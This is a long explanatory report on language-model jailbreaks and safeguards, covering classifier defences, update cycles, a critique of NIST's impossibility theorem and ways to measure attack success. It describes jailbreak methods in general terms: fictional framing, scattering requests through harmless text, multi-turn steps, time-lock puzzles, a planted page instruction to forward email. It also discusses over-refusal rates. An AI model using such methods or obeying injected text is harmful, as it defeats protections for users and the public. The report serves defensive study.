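# Continuous red-teaming, updating and operational resilience against language-model jailbreaks

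## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the cycle of testing, updating and recovery

A large language model produces text in response to instructions in ordinary language, and many models now also run software, search databases and send messages on a user's behalf. Developers want their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent misuse of a model, such as training it to refuse, screening its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use or limiting access to it. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Kumari describes the common kinds in *Explained*, a November 2026 article in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Some present a forbidden request as fiction or research, some disguise its wording, and some approach it in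 small steps over several exchanges.

No developer has shown that its safeguards stop every jailbreak. In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore urged developers and the organisations that deploy models to keep red-teaming and updating, and to prepare to limit the damage and recover. Red-teaming means making authorised attempts to defeat a system's safeguards, to find weaknesses before attackers do.

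### One request through a deployed model

Suppose a user asks a company's chatbot how to make a nerve agent. Three parties each control part of what happens next. The developer trained the underlying model and usually runs it. The deploying company built the chatbot on that model, wrote its standing instructions and chose which files and tools it can reach. The user writes the prompt, and can reword it and try again until someone closes the account.

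The earliest safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer shows the model many harmful requests before any conversation begins and trains it to decline them. The tendency to refuse is therefore part of the model and applies to everything it reads, including earlier turns. The model will usually refuse a plainly worded harmful request. But the developer also trained it to be helpful, so a jailbreak may succeed by disguising the request as one that deserves help. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes the company's defences for its Claude models against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, widely known methods get round the refusals of most models that have no further protection.

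That further protection comes mainly from classifiers, separate models that score prompts or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. An input classifier scores the nerve-agent question before the model answers it. Anthropic trained its first generation of classifiers on artificial examples that it generated from written rules. Under these rules, for instance, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly restricted class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the company's tests, these classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Kumari notes that the tests used a set of 10,000 prompts. Because the set was prepared in advance, the tests did not measure how well the classifiers hold up against a person who adjusts the attack after each failure.

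An input classifier scores only the prompt. An output classifier scores only the answer, as the model writes it, and can cut it off partway. Attackers have exploited the fact that each checks one side of the conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that an input classifier can miss a request split up and scattered through harmless material, and that an output classifier can miss an answer that makes sense only alongside the question. The researchers, all at Anthropic, replaced both with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the prompt. Red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the replacement, which is about half the rate, though the ratio is rough because there were so few.

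The exchange classifier screened better than the pair it replaced but needed about 50% more computing, so Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages. In their final system, a classifier called a probe screens all traffic. It needs very little extra computing because it reads internal values that the model already computes as it generates text. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier. OpenAI is developing similar classifiers, which can interrupt an answer or block the model's use of a tool.

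When Cunningham and colleagues ran their system alongside live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the first generation. Over-refusals, which are legitimate requests that the classifiers block or refuse, would make up at most 0.05% of exchanges, and presumably less, since some of the flagged exchanges were probably harmful. But this is an average over all users, and a biologist may get far more refusals than a novelist.

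If the request gets past all of this, the user has the answer. The developer can still review the logs afterwards, with slower and stronger classifiers than a live conversation allows, and can compare many sessions from one account. This review can reveal that a jailbreak is in use, and it gives the developer grounds to restrict or close the account. In a September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) described misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. The company wrote that in each case it disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

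The deploying company usually cannot retrain the model or the developer's classifiers, but it largely decides how much harm a successful jailbreak can do. A chatbot without tools can only return text, whereas one with access to customer records can leak or alter them. Kumari relays Microsoft's advice that companies should assume someone will manipulate the model, and should therefore restrict the data it can reach, manage user identities, screen prompts and responses, and monitor activity. She adds that companies should require human approval for sensitive tasks.

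### Universal jailbreaks, narrow jailbreaks and prompt injection

A narrow jailbreak obtains one or a few forbidden answers, while a universal jailbreak is a single reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an early version of its classifiers, 339 people got past the safeguards on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four obtained answers to all eight. Studies use different thresholds for calling a jailbreak universal. Cunningham and colleagues require it to work consistently on a majority of the target questions in a domain, while the challenge asked for all eight, so a count of universal jailbreaks means little without its threshold.

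Anthropic built its weapons safeguards to stop universal jailbreaks. When it activated them in May 2025, it stated that they were not meant to stop narrow ones. It assumed that an attacker without expert training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make such a weapon, so a jailbreak that worked only once would be of little use.

The quality of the answers matters too, because many jailbreaks make the model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions and found that its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32.3% with another. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could probably find jailbreaks that reduce competence less. Anthropic also acknowledged that its protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance is enough to do harm, and that it could not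 be sure how often this is the case.

Prompt injection is a different attack, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. For example, an employee might ask an assistant to summarise a page on which a stranger has planted an instruction to forward the employee's email. The victim is the user or the company that deployed the assistant, whereas a jailbreak is carried out by the user and usually harms people outside the conversation.

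This changes which safeguards help. Closing the account would punish the victim, and a classifier that looks for weapons knowledge would not block the forwarding of an email. Limits on what the assistant may do without approval help much more. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), the underlying weakness is that language models have trouble separating instructions from the data they receive. Prompt injection caused recurring incidents in working products during 2025, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, ranked it that year as the top risk for language-model applications.

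### Software patches and safeguard updates

Software companies have long had to deal with newly found weaknesses. When someone reports a flaw in a conventional program, an engineer can usually find the code responsible, correct it and distribute a patch. The program will then treat the same input the same way each time, so a test can confirm that the flaw is gone. Some patches are incomplete or break other functions, but the engineer can still identify the original fault.

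Refusals and classifier scores come from models that learned the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests from examples, so developers have no such lines of code to correct. Apostol Vassilev, the NIST scientist behind the June 2026 recommendations, points out that human language gives attackers a practically limitless number of ways to hide their intentions. To update a classifier, a developer typically collects examples of the new jailbreak, has a language model write variations on them, and retrains. This moves the boundary for the reported jailbreak and also for a great many prompts that nobody has examined.

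Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise, sorted them by date and retrained a classifier on variations of the first half. Attacks from the second half then succeeded 0.53% of the time, down from 11%. A conventional software patch seldom does as much against flaws that nobody has yet reported. Both halves came from the same exercise, though, so a wholly new kind of attack might succeed more often. Retraining also raised the share of harmless questions blocked in one graduate-level biology set from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected training on more harmless biology to lower that figure.

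More data will not settle every case, because some requests are inherently ambiguous. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist and a poisoner could ask the same questions about such work, and skilled attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Developers can respond by blocking more of the doubtful requests. Anthropic did this for cybersecurity in its model Claude Fable 5, using what SecurityBrief UK reports as a wider "safety margin", which also blocks some prompts that may be harmless.

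Developers therefore need to check each update in two ways. They rerun a stored set of tests, called regression tests, after every change to see whether an old jailbreak works again. They also run a set of legitimate requests to see whether the update has started to block them.

### The cycle

Red-teamers and outside researchers search for jailbreaks, and the developer rates each one by what it allows an attacker to do and how easily others could use it. The developer then updates the system to address the serious ones, and real traffic is monitored for signs that the jailbreak, or a variant of it, still works. If a jailbreak causes harm before an update is ready, the developer and the deploying company contain it by cutting off accounts, tools or, in extreme cases, the model itself. Claude Fable 5, for example, was suspended in June 2026 after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak and, as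 CybersecAsia reported, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls. Recovery means restoring service and repairing the damage. The search for jailbreaks then begins again, because the update has changed the system and attackers will adapt to it.

### Anthropic's layers since May 2025

Anthropic has published more about its version of this cycle than most developers have. In October 2024 it announced a plan for four layers: access controls, live classifiers, later monitoring by slower classifiers, and a rapid response to jailbreaks that got through. It planned to update the live classifiers regularly with data from monitoring, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report weaknesses) and red-teaming. The safeguards report of May 2025 described the system in operation, in addition to refusal training. The Risk Report of February 2026 described the same measures again.

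| Layer | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Live classifiers | Score inputs and outputs | Repeated changes for robustness and cost; a dedicated bounty before significant changes |
| Later monitoring | Stronger classifiers look for jailbreaks in use | Lower priority, because the results gave too little to act on |
| Exemptions from the classifiers | For vetted users with a business need | For individual employees of large organisations, no longer for the whole organisation |
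| Bug bounty | $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak | Up to $45,000; more than 100 active participants a month on average |
| Threat intelligence | Contractors watch forums, black markets and leaked access keys | Much the same |
| Rapid response | Classifier adjustments, often within 1 to 10 days; new defences in weeks to months | Fixes for privately reported jailbreaks took longer than the company had hoped |

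The lower priority for monitoring matters most to the cycle because Anthropic's original plan relied on monitoring to find jailbreaks that nobody had reported. With less monitoring, the company depends more on people who report jailbreaks for a bounty, red-teamers it engages and contractors who search criminal markets. The change concerns the chemical and biological safeguards, and Anthropic still investigates other misuse, as its threat report shows. In February, the company knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak against these classifiers since their launch in May 2025. It also knew of none circulating privately, but acknowledged that its contractors might have failed to get into the places where such methods are exchanged.

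The next Risk Report, from August 2026, disclosed a different kind of gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the blocking classifiers did not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also stopped flagged traffic from being recorded, so no later review could find it.

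Anthropic used another model to re-examine the transcripts. After it excluded those from its own teams and from deliberate red-teaming, 62 high-risk transcripts remained. Staff read them all and found no clearly concerning misuse. The fault was an ordinary software setting, which engineers can correct permanently, and nobody needed a jailbreak to benefit from it. Red-teaming the classifiers would not have exposed the fault, because the classifiers worked wherever they ran. Anthropic has since revised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low, and thinks it more likely than before that similar undiscovered gaps exist.

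## Why NIST argues that no fixed set of safeguards is enough

Engineers can correct the setting that left Anthropic's classifiers switched off, and that fault should not return, but NIST argues that some jailbreaks will always remain, however many a developer fixes. On 9 June 2026 the agency announced that Vassilev had proved this mathematically. According to NIST, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails (its word for safeguards) is robust against every adversarial prompt, so an attacker who finds the right prompt can still get past them.

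If that is correct, no developer can deliver complete protection, and regulators are wrong to demand it. But the proof supports a much weaker conclusion than the one announced, and the practical advice that came with it is sound for other reasons.

### The recommendations and their status

Vassilev wants developers to abandon what NIST calls the "one and done" model, in which they secure a system once and then rely on it. Instead, they would constantly red-team the system, update it and prepare for recovery.

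He wants this work to make new exploits cost more to find than attackers can spend, but he does not expect it to end jailbreaks. He compares this with zero-day exploits, which take advantage of flaws that only their finder knows about. He notes that finding and using such flaws in conventional software has often required the resources of a state. He accepts that the continuing effort may be expensive and that it provides only partial security.

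The announcement is a news release. The paper behind it, Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), is a peer-reviewed article published in IEEE Security & Privacy in May. Neither document is a NIST standard or binding on anyone.

An earlier NIST report on attacks against machine-learning systems was more cautious. Vassilev co-wrote it, and SecurityWeek reported that Northeastern University and the company Robust Intelligence collaborated on it. In remarks carried by Europe Diplomatic Magazine, he said that the available defences "currently lack robust assurances that they fully mitigate the risks", and encouraged others to develop better ones. He was judging the defences that researchers had published by then. The 2026 announcement also rules out every defence that anyone might build in future, a claim that only a theorem could justify.

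### Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem

The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a formal system contains statements it can neither prove nor refute if it is consistent, can express ordinary arithmetic and has proofs that a computer could list. In 1974 the mathematician Gregory Chaitin derived a version of this result from the length of computer programs, and Vassilev builds on that version.

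Chaitin's version depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complex a string of symbols is by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

Counting shows that complex strings exist. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven possible programs shorter than three bits: one with no bits, two with one bit and four with two. Each program outputs at most one string, so at least one of the eight strings has no program shorter than itself. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) gives the general argument. Fewer than 2ⁿ programs are shorter than n bits, so at least one of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits has complexity n or more. By the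 same count, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

Complex strings are therefore very common, yet Chaitin found that a formal system can almost never prove that a particular string is complex. Suppose a system that proves only true statements could prove, for some string, that every program that outputs it is longer than a million bits. Someone could then write a program that checks all possible proofs in order of length, stops at the first proof of this kind and prints the string it concerns. The program would have to contain the number one million, which takes 20 bits, and instructions for generating and checking proofs, which might take another 10,000. A program of 10,020 bits would then print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is impossible, so the system contains no such proof for any string.

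### The proof, step by step

Vassilev (2025), in the preprint of *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, applies this reasoning to prompts. An organisation's policy determines which prompts are unacceptable. A checker receives a statement and a proposed proof, and returns 1 only if the statement is true and the proof verifies it. Vassilev uses "checker" broadly, to cover filters, policies, technical controls and monitoring. The main version of the theorem assumes that prompts can be of any length and that computing power is unlimited.

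1. The set of unacceptable prompts is infinite. If it were finite, it would have a longest member, and adding a harmless preamble to that prompt would produce a longer one that asks for the same thing.
2. Choose a number n. For any unacceptable prompt x, consider the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n".
3. Only finitely many algorithms have length n or less, and each of them outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, the statement is true of infinitely many of them.
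4. Now write a search algorithm. It goes through the unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs in order of length, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. The number n takes up about log₂ n bits of this algorithm, and the rest has a fixed length. For large n, the whole algorithm is therefore much shorter than n.
5. If the search ever stopped, a short algorithm would have output a prompt that, according to a verified proof, no short algorithm can output. The search therefore never stops. But if the checker could verify every true statement, the search would have to stop, because step 3 guarantees that there are true statements to find. So the checker cannot verify them all.

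Vassilev concludes that, whatever the policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it and make the system release information that attackers can misuse. He adds that this applies to every kind of AI system, present or future, because they all rely on computation. The preprint's abstract describes the result as an extension of Gödel's theorem to AI. The journal abstract omits that phrase, but NIST's announcement focuses on Gödel.

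### Whether the unprovable prompt gets through

Steps 1 to 5 are essentially Chaitin's argument and are sound, given one small repair described below. The problem is the conclusion Vassilev draws from them. The checker cannot prove a statement about how far a prompt can be compressed, but a safeguard can block the prompt without that proof. It has to identify the prompt as unacceptable, which is a different matter. Vassilev gives "x is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable", where Π is the policy, as an example of something a checker might verify, but his proof uses the statement about compression instead. This objection and those that follow are based on the preprint's definitions, not on a published rebuttal.

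The theorem can apply even when a simple filter enforces a policy perfectly. Suppose a company blocks every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, because anyone can make one longer, so the theorem applies. For a large enough n, no checker can prove that any of these prompts has a complexity above n. Yet a simple word search finds every one of them. The policy is still a bad one, since it blocks historians and misses anyone who asks about explosives in other words. But those failures arise because the rule does not capture what the company wanted to prevent, which is unrelated to the theorem.

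The preprint's definitions lead to the same result. Vassilev defines the set in step 1 as the prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the policy already stops every prompt that the theorem is about. Step 4 also searches the members of this set one by one, which assumes there is a procedure for telling them apart from all other prompts. Searching through all strings instead would remove that assumption, since Chaitin's result holds for any string. But being unprovable in this sense is no sign of danger, because a long and irregular shopping list has the same property. Vassilev himself extends the argument from unacceptable prompts to all prompts, and concludes that AI systems, like people, will never be able to prove some truths.

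Another counterexample is a filter that blocks every request. It satisfies the theorem's conditions and nobody can evade it, but it is useless. A theorem that ruled out robust safeguards would therefore have to require the safeguard to let legitimate requests through, and Vassilev's theorem has no such requirement.

His conclusion could be defended for safeguards that admit whatever they cannot prove to be unacceptable, as some roughly do. Even then, the gap in what the system can prove would have to concern the statement that the safeguard relies on. A designer can instead block whatever the system cannot verify as acceptable, in which case such gaps would cause over-refusals rather than jailbreaks.

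Hasan, who credits Vassilev's work as a key inspiration, studies whether a verifier can certify acceptable behaviour. He proves that for large n no sound formal verifier can establish both that an AI system's output complies with a policy and that its complexity exceeds n. He infers that no fixed verifier can certify every complex output that complies. This does not follow, because the verifier may be able to prove compliance and fail only to prove that the complexity exceeds n. Hasan's own remedy is to attach a proof of compliance to each output for a verifier to check, which would be of little use for complex outputs if their compliance could not be proved.

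*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) makes a similar inference about language models combined with formal verifiers. It argues that because there are statements such a system cannot certify, an attacker could potentially craft an input to exploit them. The attacker might cause a failure if the system hangs on such a statement or accepts it by mistake. A system that stops after a time limit and declines to act would only be less useful.

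NIST's comparison with Gödel also needs a qualification. The announcement describes Gödel's result as a limit on what people can prove in "a system built on a finite number of rules", and treats guardrails as such a system. But the result applies only if the system can also express arithmetic with whole numbers. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, mentions a standard counterexample, the theory of real closed fields, which concerns the algebra of the real numbers. It is too weak to define the whole numbers, so it is complete, and a computer can settle any statement in it. Many safeguards, such as a list of forbidden terms, are far weaker than this theory.

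The theorem leaves open whether a perfect safeguard exists, but Help Net Security, among others, reported the strong version as established.

### Prompts of limited length

Real models accept text only up to a fixed length, called the context window, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev gives a second theorem for this setting, with almost the same proof. He splits the proof into two cases, but the argument fails in one and needs an extra condition in the other.

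Every unacceptable prompt x might be the output of some algorithm of length n or less. The statement "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n" would then be false for every unacceptable prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in this case because the checker never accepts the statement. But the theorem is that there is a true statement the checker cannot verify, and a checker should reject false statements.

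In the remaining case, some unacceptable prompts have a complexity above n, and the argument again uses the search algorithm. The original argument relied on making n as large as necessary, so that the search algorithm would be short compared with n. Limiting the length of prompts also limits their complexity, because a program can always output a prompt by containing it in full. Vassilev puts the average token, the unit in which models process text, at four characters. A window of a million tokens therefore holds about four million characters, or 32 million bits at eight bits per character. If n is much above 32 million, the statement that a prompt's complexity exceeds n is false for every prompt that fits in the window.

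The proof can thus succeed only if the search algorithm, including the checker it runs, is shorter than this ceiling. That may well be true of any checker that people would write, but the theorem covers every possible checker, and some are longer. For example, a checker could contain a table with the complexity of every possible prompt. Nobody could build such a table, but it is logically possible in a finite setting. The checker would verify all the true statements of this kind, and it would be too long for the contradiction to arise.

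Vassilev makes a much stronger argument when he observes that no organisation could test every prompt, because there are not enough resources on Earth. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible prompts of just 300 bits (fewer than 40 characters), which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes the same situation in computer science terms. If a model's inputs have a fixed length and it always finishes its computation, then the question of whether it always behaves acceptably is decidable but intractable. A computer could answer it by checking every input, but would never finish in practice.

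This limit comes from the resources needed to try every input, and engineers can sometimes get round such limits by guaranteeing something about all inputs without trying each one. In an example from Melo and colleagues, a program called a "judge" decides whether each answer is acceptable, and the system replaces any answer the judge rejects with a standard one that it accepts. No prompt can then produce an answer that the judge would reject. This method requires extra computing and makes the system somewhat less useful.

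That construction is about the closest thing to a direct counterexample to the claim that no fixed safeguard can be robust. It works perfectly for whatever the judge defines as unacceptable, but nobody knows how to write a judge for language models that captures everything people mean by harmful. An output classifier is an attempt to learn such a judge from examples, and attackers look for the cases it gets wrong. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

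Using a theorem proved by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, their paper also shows that no program can decide, for every possible AI system, whether that system always satisfies the judge. They stress that this result concerns arbitrary systems. A developer has to secure one particular system, and can design it so that its properties are easier to establish.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that finiteness helps less than Melo and colleagues suppose. Checking one finite system does not guarantee the safety of all finite systems, and an AI that modifies itself may become any of a great many others. He concedes that a computer could in principle decide whether one fixed system is safe at one moment, and a deployed chatbot is such a system until its developer changes it. His argument therefore gives little support to Vassilev's second theorem, but it is a good reason not to assume that a guarantee for one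 version carries over to the next.

### Results that rest on other assumptions

Other researchers have reached pessimistic conclusions by different routes, and some of their results bear more directly on jailbreaks. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters placed between users and a model. Unlike Vassilev, they require the filter to be useful. It must accept, with high probability, innocent prompts from a source that generates a wide variety of them, which rules out a filter that blocks everything. They also require the filter to be faster than the model because, they argue, a filter as powerful as the model could replace it, and someone would then have to make sure that the filter itself was safe.

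The main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. One well-known type requires a long chain of multiplications, each depending on the one before, so adding computers does not speed it up. An attacker could in theory hide a harmful request in such a puzzle inside an innocent-looking prompt. A model that runs long enough can solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a filter that runs for much less time cannot even detect that the request is there. The conclusion depends on the widely held but unproven assumption that nobody can solve these puzzles quickly.

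Ball and colleagues prove related results for other arrangements, which differ in what they assume and in which filters they cover.

| Arrangement | Assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| The filter screens prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model |
| The filter screens prompts; attacker and model share a secret key | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Any with a practical running time |
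| The filter screens prompts; the attacker uses the model's public key | Public-key encryption exists | Any with a practical running time, even if they know the key |
| The filter screens answers | Time-lock puzzles exist | Any with a practical running time, even if slower than the model |
| The filter rewrites prompts | A watermark (a concealed mark in text) survives the rewriting | Efficient filters limited to that kind of rewriting |

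These theorems prove that models exist for which a harmful prompt or answer gets past the filter. Ball and colleagues build those models for the purpose and admit that they may behave in a contrived way. But they argue that contrived weaknesses have often turned into real ones, and cite a 2016 attack on programs running on the Ethereum blockchain, in which thieves used a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical to steal more than $60 million. That is a good reason to take the results seriously, though a developer cannot tell from them whether its own model is vulnerable.

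The result about answers also applies only to cases in which harm is too difficult for either the model or the filter to judge. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Complete instructions for making a nerve agent would presumably be easier to recognise as harmful, at least for a classifier trained on chemistry.

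The theorems apply to filters without full access to the model's internal workings, and Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters alone cannot make a model safe. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built for Anthropic reads values from inside the model, so the theorems do not cover it. Nobody has proved that such probes are robust, but these theorems do not rule it out.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved components. A prompt can make the badly behaved component more likely to determine the answer, and a longer prompt can do so more strongly. Under the paper's assumptions, for any behaviour to which the model gives a probability above zero, there is a prompt that will bring it out. Training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it would therefore leave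 the model open to attack. The result depends on real models resembling such mixtures, and it does not cover a separate classifier that checks the answer before the user sees it.

Glukhov and colleagues, in *LLM Censorship: A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?* (2023), make two arguments about screening text by its meaning. The first is that no program can always determine whether a text has a forbidden meaning, because a model can be instructed to produce programs and encoded text. This argument relies on Rice's theorem and, like the theorem, rules out only a procedure that works in every case. A cautious filter can still block text it cannot interpret. The second argument is that an attacker can obtain several permissible answers and combine them into something impermissible. This is harder to prevent because each answer is acceptable on its own, so a system that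 examines one exchange at a time may have nothing to detect.

### What the advice depends on

NIST's recommendations do not depend on any of these theorems. Red-teaming is worthwhile if a competent team could probably find jailbreaks that the developer has missed, and there is good evidence from experience that it could. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (May 2026) describes how researchers have kept finding new weaknesses since late 2022 as developers closed old ones. Researchers in Italy, for example, got 31 AI systems to ignore their safety controls by phrasing requests as poetry. Matt Fredrikson, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who also runs an AI security company, told the newspaper that determined people can bypass guardrails, "sometimes without significant effort". Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents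 succeeded almost every time.

Alongside the theorem, Help Net Security reports a Stanford finding that fine-tuning attacks, which change the model itself by training it further, bypassed the safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and of GPT-4o in 57%. These figures show that safeguards inside a model are fragile if an attacker can retrain it, but they do not measure how often a prompt succeeds.

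Vassilev's preprint also contains an informal argument, based on the ambiguity of language, that explains this record better than the theorem does. The questions about captopril illustrated this ambiguity. His own example, "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", could come from someone interested in history, a cryptography student or a criminal. Updating can improve the balance between jailbreaks and over-refusals, but it cannot eliminate both if the safeguard has only the text to judge by.

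The ambiguity of language is also a plausible explanation for why language models are easier to attack than conventional software. The theorem cannot explain this difference. Vassilev's proof applies to anything that relies on computation, including the code that checks what someone types into an ordinary web form, yet he regards exploits for conventional software as difficult and expensive to find. The difficulty and expense of finding an exploit must therefore depend on something other than the existence of unprovable statements.

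Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, distinguish the claim that a system is safe, which covers every possible input, from the claim that something has a proof, which one checked proof can settle. One successful attack refutes a safety claim, but no number of failed attacks can establish that a system is safe against all prompts. That would take a general proof, which would need an exact definition of harm. Red-teaming can still support narrower claims, such as that a skilled team with a stated budget found no universal jailbreak.

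The recommendation to keep updating depends on evidence that updates work. The theorem cannot provide that evidence, because it applies equally to a policy before and after an update. Vassilev reasonably argues that prompts which defeated the old policy may fail against the new one, but only experiments can show how many will fail. In Anthropic's test, retraining on older attacks made later ones far less successful. If retraining had made no difference, the theorem would still have held, but developers would have had good reason to spend the money on something else.

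Preparing to limit damage makes sense when a successful attack is likely enough and harmful enough to justify the expense. Suppose a company estimates a 2% chance of a serious jailbreak in the next year and a resulting loss of $50 million. The expected loss is $1 million, so a measure that halves the damage is worth up to $500,000 a year. A proof that some successful prompt exists would not provide the 2% estimate, because the prompt might be easy to find or practically impossible to find. Even a filter proven to be perfect would leave some risk, because someone might switch it off by mistake, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

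## How to measure the effort needed to break a safeguard

A company that wants to put a figure such as 2% on its risk has to get it from testing. Testers most often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden result under a stated number of tries. Some instead estimate how much money an attacker would spend, or how many hours an expert would work, before finding a jailbreak. These figures depend on which harms the testers try to bring about, what kind of attacker they imitate, that attacker's budget, and what the testers count as success.

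The effort measured depends on which harms are tested, because developers protect some subjects much better than others. Davies, who leads a red team at the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that it took about five hours to get content on biological misuse from a model and ten minutes to get other harmful content. An average over all subjects would have hidden this thirtyfold difference.

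Testers also imitate attackers who make very different amounts of effort. For the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, researchers sent each prompt to 27 models once, with no jailbreak and no retry after a refusal. They call their results a lower bound, since even an ordinary user would try harder. By contrast, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Davies's team used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot that had refused to help with a biological weapon, and eventually got the instructions.

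The number of attempts allowed can greatly change the measured success rate of an attack. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%. A developer could accurately report either number for the same safeguard.

To define success, testers have to decide how complete an answer must be and how many answers a jailbreak must obtain. In Anthropic's public challenge, four people passed every level, but only one used a truly universal jailbreak. It also helps to know how the system behaves when nobody is attacking it. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that scores a system by the same criteria under normal conditions and under attack, so the difference shows how much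 the jailbreaks achieved.

### Repeated tries and tests without a success

Suppose a safeguard blocks 99.9% of attempts, and a failed attempt does not change the chance that the next one succeeds. The probability that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If an attacker sends 1,000 small variations on one idea, a classifier that blocks one of them will probably block most of the others, so the true chance of success may be well below 63%. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may have a higher chance than 63%.

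Similar arithmetic limits what testers can conclude when every attack fails. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 1,500 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.2%. So testers who see no success in 1,500 tries can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.2%. The rule of three gives nearly the same limit by dividing three by the number of tries. Even at a rate of 0.2%, an attacker with 1,000 independent tries would have about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

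The 0.2% limit also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. If the testers sampled from a list of published jailbreaks, the limit does not apply to methods invented later.

### Why a fixed list overstates robustness

Many tests use a fixed list of known attacks, which developers can also read and use to update their safeguards. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expect jailbreaks copied word for word from public sources to work less well, because developers fix the ones that circulate widely. They found it more productive to express the idea behind a public jailbreak in a new way. Real attackers can do the same, so a high score on a fixed list partly reflects how diligently the developer has dealt with old attacks.

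An adaptive attack changes in response to the defence it meets. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models out of 100 on PAIR, an automated adaptive attack, and on two sets of more direct jailbreaks. Higher scores mean the model resisted more often.

| Model | First direct set | Second direct set | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
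| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 64.9 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99 |

Grok 4.1 scores slightly higher than GPT-5 on the direct attacks, but under the adaptive attack its score is about half as high. The overall score in *aiXamine* is the average of the three columns, so Grok 4.1 still gets a respectable 78, which hides most of its weakness against the adaptive attack.

Older results support this. In January 2025, NIST reported that newly designed attacks hijacked an AI agent far more often than known ones did. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences they tested.

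A good result against one adaptive method doesn't show that a model will resist others. Qwen3.5-27B resisted PAIR 99% of the time, but a different search method might succeed more often. The model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are also public, so an attacker can retrain it to remove its refusals, which no test of prompts would measure.

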